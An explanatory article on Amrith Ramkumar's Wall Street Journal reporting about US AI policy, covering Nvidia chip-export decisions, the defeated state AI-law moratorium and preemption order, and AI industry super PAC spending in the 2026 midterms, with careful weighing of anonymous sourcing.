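# Amrith Ramkumar's Wall Street Journal Reporting on AI Policy in Washington

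## Who is Amrith Ramkumar, and what does he cover?

Amrith Ramkumar is a Wall Street Journal reporter who covers technology policy in Washington. Since 2025 much of his work has been about artificial intelligence: which chips American companies may sell abroad, whether states may regulate AI, how the industry spends money on elections, and how the Trump administration deals with the companies that build the most capable models. He writes news, so the opinions in his stories are those of the officials, executives and researchers he interviews.

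Ramkumar reported on finance before he covered AI policy. He joined the Journal as a markets intern after graduating from Duke University in 2017, according to *Amrith Ramkumar*, a speaker's biography from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In New York he wrote about stocks, commodities such as lithium and cobalt, and special-purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which are shell companies that raise money on the stock market and then merge with a private business, taking it public without its own initial public offering. He next covered clean energy, and then technology and cryptocurrency policy in Washington.

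Ramkumar works in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, which readers sometimes confuse with its opinion section. A 2022 version of the Journal's published standards describes two departments under separate editors, who both answer to the chief executive of Dow Jones, the paper's publisher. The opinion pages openly promote free markets, but a Journal editorial against AI regulation doesn't show what Ramkumar thinks.

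### The people and the terms

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and still advises him. AFP reported in October 2026 that Trump was likely to give the post to his intelligence chief, Jay Clayton (Digital Journal, *Trump expected to name intel chief Clayton as AI czar*, 2026). Sacks favors light regulation and accuses Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, of regulatory capture, meaning that it shapes regulation to serve itself. Ramkumar relayed Sacks's accusation in a September 2026 television interview (PBS News Hour, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, often speaks about the dangers of AI and has been in a dispute with the White House over how the government should treat his company and its models.

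Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use to train and run their models. In July 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth more than $4 trillion. Huang talks to Trump often. He wants to keep selling to China, and he has lobbied against state AI laws.

Some legal terms recur in his coverage. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it cannot by itself repeal a state law. Much of the fight over state AI laws concerns this difference. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Export controls are federal limits on selling certain technology to foreigners or giving them access to it. For most of this period they concerned AI chips, and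 in 2026 they began to involve AI models as well.

### How he builds a story

Many of his best-known stories are labeled "exclusive", which the Journal uses for stories it says it obtained before other outlets. The label reflects the paper's policy as much as his own style, since the Journal's published aim is to break every important scoop in its core areas. A typical exclusive on this beat reconstructs a private meeting or reveals a decision the government has not yet announced. Sources can lose their jobs for disclosing such information, so the stories often rely on anonymous sources, usually described with a phrase such as "people familiar with the matter".

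Elena Cherney, who leads the Journal's standards team, told Sullivan and Gerstein in *Thirteen Journalists on How They Are Rethinking Ethics* that a paper using unnamed sources is in effect asking readers to take its word. She said editors should vet the sources and then tell readers as much as possible about how those people got their information, for example whether they attended the meeting or read the document. She added that fear of leak investigations has made this harder, especially with sources in the US government, where Ramkumar does much of his reporting. In its published standards, the Journal also promises to give everyone involved in an article a chance to comment before it appears, and to try to indicate where an unnamed source's biases might lie.

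Readers can check parts of such a story against public acts, such as whether the government issued a license or the president signed an order. Named people can confirm or deny what the paper attributes to them, and rival newsrooms can find their own sources. Accounts of private discussions are much harder to check, because readers usually don't know how many people spoke to the paper, whether they were present, or what they stood to gain. Shared bylines add a smaller uncertainty, because readers can't tell which reporter obtained which fact.

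### The chip-export stories

His coverage of Nvidia's sales abroad is a good test of his reporting because the government repeatedly changed its policy, and each change can be compared with what he wrote.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for Chinese customers under earlier export controls, which cost the company billions of dollars. The government reversed itself in July. Huang and Ramkumar (2025) reported in *Nvidia wins ok to sell AI chip to China again* that Nvidia had received assurances that it could resume sales, days after Jensen Huang met Trump. (The first reporter is Raffaele Huang, who shares the executive's surname.) The Indian newspaper Mint ran the story with its original byline.

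Other outlets reported the same basic facts. A New York Times report, which ran in India's Deccan Herald as *US has lifted restrictions on AI chip sales to China, says Nvidia*, also placed the reversal shortly after a meeting between Huang and Trump. Kurtenbach (2025), in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*, reported the approval for the Associated Press. But the Times report and the AP account in Newsday both cite the same post on Nvidia's blog, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Journal also relied on Nvidia for the administration's promise to grant licenses, which it reported "according to the company". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licenses, provided firmer confirmation. According to Fortune (2025), he defended the sales on CNBC in mid-July, arguing that the United States should sell China enough to get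 its developers "addicted" to American technology, and dismissed the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

The reversal was real, but the reason for it is less clear. Mint credited Huang in its headline and subheading, saying his case had "proved persuasive". Huang disagreed, and Windows Central's *I don't think I changed his mind* (2025) takes its title from his answer. He had an obvious reason to be modest, since a president may not enjoy reading that a chief executive changed his mind. But Fortune offered another explanation, that Chinese pressure had probably played a part. The public evidence shows little more than that the meeting came before the decision.

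The August deal raised the same problem. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and Huang got him down to 15%, so one of the two negotiators had described a private negotiation on the record within days. The reasoning behind the deal stayed in dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Fortune also quotes, said the aim was to stop the Chinese company Huawei from setting the world's technical standards. Officials who spoke to The Wire China (2025) saw much less strategy. They said the administration had gutted the National Security Council and other bodies that used to drive export policy, which left China technology policy to the president's whim. Many of the people in that article were also anonymous, so a reader who uses it to check an account of White House decision-making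 would again be relying on unnamed officials.

Washington's permission did not guarantee any sales. In September, Ramkumar (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Huang walks an AI tightrope between US, China* that China had told its companies not to buy an Nvidia chip. That same week, Trump was praising Nvidia for investing $5 billion in Intel, a struggling American chipmaker in which the government had recently taken a 10% stake. By the end of October, Bloomberg was also describing Beijing's efforts to steer Chinese firms away from the processors that Washington had cleared.

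In May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in the United States in return for access to Nvidia's chips. On October 2, the Journal reported that the deal was stuck, frustrating Huang and some senior officials, according to Tanna's (2025) Reuters summary, *Delays to Trump's UAE chips deal frustrate Nvidia's Jensen Huang, officials*. The deal was stuck because Lutnick wanted the Emiratis to complete their investments before he approved any exports. investingLive (2025), drawing on the Journal's report, named Sacks among those frustrated by the delay. Readers without a Journal subscription had to rely on such summaries, which differ on the size of the deal. investingLive puts it at several hundred thousand chips a year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report* describes an exchange of up to a billion dollars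 of investment for a billion dollars' worth of chips, which would be far fewer chips.

Within days of the Journal's story, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had issued licenses for several billion dollars' worth of chips. Arabian Business relayed the report to Gulf readers in *US okays licenses to Nvidia to export chips to the UAE*. Bloomberg also put the delay at nearly five months, as the Journal had. The news made the Journal's story out of date but did not contradict it. It is unclear whether the Journal's report sped up the licenses. The approval was also narrower than the headlines suggested. According to the Arab Gulf States Institute's analysis *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, the licenses reportedly covered exports to American customers in the Emirates. That left open how many chips Emirati companies would get.

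*Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025), published in early November, depends more on unnamed sources than any other story in this series. It describes the days before Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on October 30. Huang had asked for permission to sell China chips from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation and far more capable than the H20. Trump wanted to raise the request with Xi, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio told him the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centers. Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also opposed them, and Trump dropped the idea. The reporters cite "current and former administration officials" for all of this.

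Trump had already confirmed the outcome. Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025) reports that on the day of the meeting, he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed Nvidia's access to China in general but not Blackwell sales. The Journal added the reason, which Trump's remarks don't address. Its account is plausible, and Lutnick's part in it fits his July argument, which supported selling China Nvidia's fourth-best chip but not its best. But officials who had just won an argument also had a motive to publicize their win. Steve Adler, a former editor who now directs a journalism ethics program at New York University, argues in Sullivan and Gerstein's collection that reporters should give adequate space to the apparent motives of anonymous sources. The opening of the November article describes the sources' employment but doesn't mention which side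 they took.

Wei and colleagues called the decision a victory for Rubio and the other advisers over Huang, but it was short-lived. On December 3 Huang met separately with Trump and with Republican senators, as Brown (2025) reported for the AP in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*. Less than a week later Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell but well ahead of the H20. This time he required a 25% surcharge, and only "approved customers" would receive shipments, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including the Nvidia chips bound for China. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) describes the tariff as part of the arrangement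 by which the government takes revenue from the sales. The advisers had kept Blackwell out of the Busan talks, but they had not settled whether China could buy powerful Nvidia chips, so the November headline alone would have given readers the wrong idea of where policy was heading.

A last story from that November shows that Nvidia also had opponents within the tech industry. The Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft were backing the GAIN AI Act, which would have restricted Nvidia's exports by making chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Supporters of the bill cited national security, but Amazon and Microsoft are also among Nvidia's largest customers and stood to get priority for its chips. Tech companies on this beat therefore can't be assumed to want the same policies.

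### The rest of the beat

Besides chips, Ramkumar covers the copyright dispute, in which writers, publishers and studios object to AI companies training models on their work without payment. In July 2025 the Journal reported exclusively that the White House was preparing an executive order against "woke AI", meaning models that officials considered left-leaning. Trump signed one within days, setting conditions on the models that federal agencies may buy. In September 2025 the Journal reported, also exclusively, that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was about to question AI companies about their chatbots' effects on children. The commission sent demands for information to seven companies the following week. Stories like these are the easiest kind of anonymously sourced reporting to check, because they predict public acts.

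## What did he report about the attempts to override state AI laws?

In 2025 AI companies and their allies in the White House tried twice to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate defeated the first attempt, a moratorium on state AI laws, in July. The second ended in December with an executive order. Ramkumar covered the politics of both in *How a Bold Plan to Ban State AI Laws Fell Apart—and Divided Trumpworld* (July 2025) and *The Silicon Valley Campaign to Win Trump Over on AI Regulation* (December 2025).

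### The moratorium and the tax bill

The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws, both existing and new, for ten years. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed the idea in 2024, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas took it up. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 laws the moratorium would have blocked, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

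House Republicans put the moratorium in Trump's tax and spending bill. Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could pass one without Democratic votes. Some House Republicans voted for the bill without knowing it included the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia admitted two weeks after the vote that she had missed the provision in the 940-page bill, and said she would have voted no had she known.

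Senate rules also keep provisions out of a budget bill if they have little to do with the budget. Cruz's version of the ban would therefore have denied states that regulated AI access to a $500 million federal fund, which critics said would come out of money for rural broadband. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reports that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version, and that opponents of the ban included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

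Trump's advisers disagreed about the moratorium. Sacks, Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, backed it. Others worried that states would find it harder to regulate social media and protect children, according to Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025). Axios also credited the Journal with reporting that Steve Bannon had helped fuel the opposition. Bannon, a former Trump adviser, hosts the podcast *War Room* and speaks for a populist wing of Trump's movement that distrusts large technology companies.

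In May 2026, Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026) wrote in *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* that Vice President JD Vance had been a go-between for supporters of the moratorium and the Trump allies who were fighting it. The story was mostly about the government's response to an Anthropic model, and it gave the claim one sentence and no source. But the claim fits what Vance said at the time. In June 2025, he said that he could "go both ways" on the moratorium and didn't expect it to survive in the final bill, according to IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium*, which relayed a Politico report.

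### Why the Senate removed it

The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who has long campaigned for online child-safety laws. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years. Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart* reported that the compromise exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material and on the use of a person's likeness without consent. On Monday night, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Early on Tuesday, July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

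Like the Journal, the Associated Press attributed the defeat to a split among conservatives in *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). The AP credited more groups than the Journal did, naming the Heritage Foundation, children's safety groups, and Republican governors and state legislators as well as Bannon's circle. It also quoted people from both sides by name. Thierer, whose side had lost, told the AP that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" had made the difference. His explanation deserves some weight because he had no obvious reason to flatter his opponents.

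Bannon's own influence is harder to judge. Mike Davis, a conservative activist and frequent guest on Bannon's show, told the AP that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral. Trump did stay silent on the night of the vote, but only Davis's word links that silence to his advice. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, in The Verge, gives the fullest account of the campaign. Bannon told her that he had called Blackburn on Monday and promised his audience's support if she dropped the compromise. Davis said that 3,000 listeners had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Republican staffers and lobbyists also credited the two men, but Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

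Blackburn also had her own reason to withdraw. On Sunday night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis arguing that the compromise might not protect the child-safety laws she cared about, and advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders the next day. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes this as an important factor in her reversal. Its author guessed that the moratorium would have passed if it had covered only state laws on extreme AI risks, and Blackburn's willingness to accept a deal with child-safety exceptions supports that guess.

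The vote made the defeat look more lopsided than it was. Even Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had played little part in the dispute, voted to keep it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that opposes heavy regulation of business, said that Republican leaders had wanted a unanimous vote to reunite the party once they knew they had lost. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a blog post by an opponent of the moratorium, quotes his explanation and accepts it. By Nguyen's count, the Senate was split roughly 50–50 when Blackburn changed sides. With the Senate so closely divided, the moratorium's supporters had good reason to try again.

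### The campaign for an executive order

Ramkumar's December story describes how the industry won Trump over. In November, Huang complained to Trump in the Oval Office about a patchwork of state AI rules, and Trump then floated an executive order against those rules. Huang made the same case publicly on December 3, telling reporters that state-by-state regulation would "drag this industry into a halt" and harm national security (Newsio, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang talks chip restrictions with Trump*, 2025).

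Trump used similar language that November, when he demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as quoted by WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation. But supporters of the moratorium had been complaining about a patchwork all summer, so the shared wording doesn't show that Huang changed Trump's mind. Huang was also one lobbyist among many. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) credits Sacks with championing the order and describes months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future was also pressing for a single national rule. As with the H20 chip, the evidence that Huang met Trump before the decision is stronger than the evidence that he caused it.

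Trump first asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, either in the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass, or in a separate bill. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Three days later, Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the order floated in November was under consideration again. Populists then pitched two alternative drafts to the White House, without success. Trump signed the order on December 11.

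### What the order can and cannot do

In the order, Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to ABA Journal. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the state laws it considers a problem. States with such laws could lose federal grants, including money for broadband, according to *Why President Trump signed an executive order to block state AI regulations* (Cooper, 2025). Cruz's version of the moratorium, which Congress had refused to enact, included a similar threat to broadband money.

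State laws stay in force despite the order until a court blocks them, Congress overrides them or the states repeal them. The order reflects this limit by committing the administration to "act with the Congress" on a national standard (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Lawyers interviewed for E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI* called the approach clever but expected it to face considerable hurdles in court. They also thought the threat of lawsuits and lost funding could discourage states from passing AI laws.

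That happened in some places, partly because the White House also lobbied state legislators directly. In Utah, supporters of an AI bill blamed its failure on a White House memo that arrived mid-session. The speaker of Florida's House refused to bring up an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, saying that he shared the White House's view. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported both cases in March. In April the Journal, citing lawmakers and lobbyists, reported that the campaign had reached at least six Republican-led states, including Utah, Florida, Nebraska, Missouri, Tennessee and Louisiana. *Trump Is Correct* (2026), a column in favor of preemption, quotes the Journal article.

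Elsewhere the pressure had less effect. Six months after Trump signed the order, states were passing more AI laws, according to an AP report carried by Fortune (2026). The laws covered children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. But legislators had dropped some earlier, broader proposals, so the laws that passed were often narrower.

### The arguments for and against preemption

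Supporters of preemption say that a company selling software nationwide can't easily follow fifty sets of rules, and that start-ups would find it hardest because they can't afford large legal departments. They also argue that time spent on compliance helps China catch up. Some conservatives have a more partisan worry that large Democratic states will set the rules for everyone. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) notes that Vance has argued preemption is needed to keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future.

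The figure of fifty rulebooks exaggerates the burden on the companies that build frontier models. By July 2025, 38 states had adopted about 100 AI laws that year, but many dealt with particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes. The strictest safety rules for developers came from two states, California and New York, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). A company that sells hiring software across the country has more reason to complain of a patchwork. AI companies also kept building more capable models in 2026 while states kept legislating, contrary to Huang's prediction of a halt.

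Opponents usually begin with child safety. They also appeal to states' rights. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, told the AP that many industries already cope with different state and local rules. Their best argument is that Congress has passed no general AI law that could replace what the states have done. Blackburn said the states had passed protections that Washington had failed to enact, including those for child safety and copyright.

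Much of the disagreement is about whether Congress would use the time a moratorium gave it. Supporters said a pause would let lawmakers write one good national law. The history of online privacy gives reason for doubt. After states passed their own privacy laws, Congress failed to pass a federal one, partly because its members couldn't agree on whether it should override the state laws (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, took a middle position, telling the AP she wanted a limited federal law on national security and interstate commerce that would leave states free to protect their residents.

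### Preemption in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House released a framework that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to The Next Web (2026). The framework also covered child protection, copyright and free speech, so it offered more federal policy than the moratorium had. It would override state laws on developers' liability and create no new federal regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

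Some opponents of the ten-year moratorium liked the framework better, including Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, who saw it as a step in the right direction. Riki Parikh of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI agreed that one federal standard would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but said in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the framework did too little to hold companies accountable and "does not earn the right" to replace those laws.

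Two proposals followed in June, including a draft of the Great American AI Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). This ban would be shorter and narrower than the one the Senate rejected, though it appears to cover the safety laws in California and New York. One AI safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

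Meanwhile, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was offering senators its support for bills on children's online safety and deepfakes if Congress agreed to override some state AI laws. Blackburn led the negotiations, and the package included her Kids Online Safety Act. Politico had reported that she accepted Cruz's compromise in 2025 partly because she thought it would help the same bill. Sacks had left his White House post by the time of the White House offer, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the official continuing his work on preemption.

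By early December 2026, Congress had still not preempted state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested each federal attempt since the 2025 order, was arguing that no president or agency can erase such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control but thinks the change could lead to a federal standard. A preemption bill would then need support from Democratic leaders as well as Trump's signature, so the industry would probably have to accept stronger federal rules in exchange for weaker state ones.

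## What did he report about the AI industry's election money?

After the Senate rejected the moratorium, some of its supporters turned to elections. On August 25, 2025, eight weeks after the vote, Ramkumar and his colleague Brian Schwartz reported that technology investors and executives were putting more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs. The Journal labeled their story, *Silicon Valley Launches Pro-AI PACs to Defend Industry in Midterm Elections*, an exclusive.

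### The launch of Leading the Future

Leading the Future's backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists the same names, but it could have taken them from the group's press release. The group planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio before moving on to the midterms, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

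The group's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, told the Journal they wanted to counter a broad movement to delay the use of AI in the economy. PYMNTS, which relayed their statement, noted that the group's platform echoed the views of David Sacks, who wanted private companies to drive America's lead over China. Despite this, NBC News reported in October 2025 that the group had irked the White House.

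The $100 million was largely a pledge, and the biggest donors had paid only a quarter of it when the story ran. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a campaign-money tracker run by the writer Molly White, lists the dates of the largest donations. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each on August 22, three days before publication. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in September, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave the same amounts again in February 2026. These four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the tracker shows the network's super PACs raising, so support was narrower than "Silicon Valley" in the Journal's headline suggests.

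The group's own totals are higher. It announced in early 2026 that it had raised $125 million, and by April it was claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But the lead super PAC raised only $50.1 million in 2025, according to filings cited in Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). It raised another $25.2 million in the first three months of 2026, according to its report to the Federal Election Commission (2026). NOTUS explained that part of the gap exists because the $125 million also covered affiliated super PACs and nonprofit groups. One of those nonprofits, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the remainder the backers have paid.

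### How a super PAC network gains influence

A super PAC influences a race by buying its own ads for or against a candidate. Leading the Future passes money to two smaller super PACs: Think Big, which spends in Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends in Republican ones. So the same donors can pay for a conservative message in one district and a liberal message in another.

The model is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, where Vlasto had been chief spokesman. As Sledge describes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), the industry raises a very large sum, spends it against candidates who oppose the rules it prefers, and supports allies in both parties. Much of the effect depends on fear. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake claimed credit almost immediately, as White recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).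 A senator who sees that may decide not to risk voting against the industry, which then gets the vote without spending anything in that senator's state.

The ads usually have little to do with AI. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad calling the Republican Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad never mentioned AI explicitly and came closest with a line about technology investment to "defeat China". Researchers who had collected more than 175 ads by August said most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Gober won his primary and knows who paid for the ad, but his voters had not been asked what they thought about AI regulation.

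The money is also hard to trace because Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, adds that the network did not respond to his request for comment.

### What executives gained from courting Trump

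Six weeks before the super PAC story, the Journal's *Sam Altman Is Up, Tim Cook Is Down* rated how technology executives were faring under Trump. The ratings covered antitrust, trade, deregulation, government contracts and each executive's relationship with the president. According to Bloomingbit's *WSJ analyzes Big Tech's 'Report Card on Trump'*, the winners were Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google were rated neutral, and Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook were down (Hong, 2025).

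Donations did not explain the Journal's ratings. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* lists a $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund for each of Altman, Cook and Musk. Apple depended on imports that Trump was taxing, and Musk had quarreled with him, while OpenAI and Nvidia stood to gain from deregulation. The ratings were judgments made at one moment, but Huang's has held up well, since Trump later let Nvidia sell more chips to China.

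Ramkumar also reported that summer on Democrats' attempts to win back technology donors. Leading the Future gave these donors a way to support friendly politicians in both parties. By Citation Needed's count, the network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. Wired reported that Brockman, one of the network's donors, had also given millions to Trump.

### Carson's group and Anthropic's money

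Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network in late 2025. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and allied super PACs, again with one for each party. The network wants stronger safeguards on AI and opposes preemption. (The Journal's November 2025 article on the two sides' war chests is by Laura J. Nelson, not Ramkumar.)

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Ramkumar's May story about Anthropic's Mythos model, written with two colleagues, mentions the company's contribution to Carson's group. In July, Anthropic gave another $20 million, for a total of $40 million. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The gifts can still free up unrestricted donations for campaigns by covering the nonprofit's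 other costs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the network, according to Sledge.

By the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days. Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that the group's organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against spending by Leading the Future's side. Like Build American AI, the group doesn't disclose its donors, but Carson said they included employees of OpenAI and Google, according to a CNBC article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

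The same article reported that the two networks are closer on policy than their attacks on each other suggest. Both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online. They differ most over preemption, since Leading the Future wants one national framework, but their positions on it aren't complete opposites.

Each side defends its spending as a response to a threat. Supporters of Leading the Future say that heavy regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. When Anthropic announced its first gift, it said that decisions about AI policy would soon affect nearly every part of public life and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". Sacha Haworth, whose organization collects the ads, explains the industry's super PACs differently: "they want to write the rules in their favor". The big donors to Leading the Future have money or careers invested in AI companies.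 Anthropic has a commercial interest too, and Sacks makes a similar complaint about that side when he alleges regulatory capture. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments against other evidence, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

### The Bores race

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Sledge counted $50.7 million in spending by the two networks on all the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million of that $21.3 million against him, which leaves about $13 million from Public First in his support, although Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Public First's figure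 at about $15 million.

Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he lost to Micah Lasher. But his loss is weak evidence that the group's attacks worked, because much more AI money backed him than opposed him. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not get a clear opponent of regulation in place of Bores.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Just before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The crypto playbook doesn't work for AI* that he had gained support after being attacked. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". After the result, one critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that Leading the Future had not celebrated and concluded that "they know they were not responsible for it". The lack of celebration is weak evidence, though, and both Bores and the critic had reasons to play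 down the attacks.

Other legislators could conclude from the race that sponsoring an AI safety law may draw $8 million of hostile advertising, but may also attract more than that in support. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PAC money in his run for the state Senate and won.

### The November results

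After the primaries, the industry's network became more cautious. When Sledge published his analysis on October 29, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told him the super PACs had probably realized how unpopular AI had become. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

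The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where the network spent about $5 million supporting Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) writes that opposition to data centers influenced several important races.

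Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But most Republicans backed by either Public First's network or Leading the Future's lost, according to Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many of those Republicans might have lost regardless of what AI groups did. Leading the Future had put most of its supportive spending behind Republicans, so it could have done badly even if no voter had cared about AI.

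The results look even worse when crypto money is included. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. Most of that money came from crypto, however. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

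High success rates can be just as misleading. Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were already favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A network's success rate depends partly on which races it chooses, because it will win safe seats without affecting the result and lose close races it could not have won.

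Both AI networks spent money supporting Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican, so his result would not show which network's spending had worked. Public First also spent about $262,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won. Crypto groups spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, so Public First can claim little of the credit.

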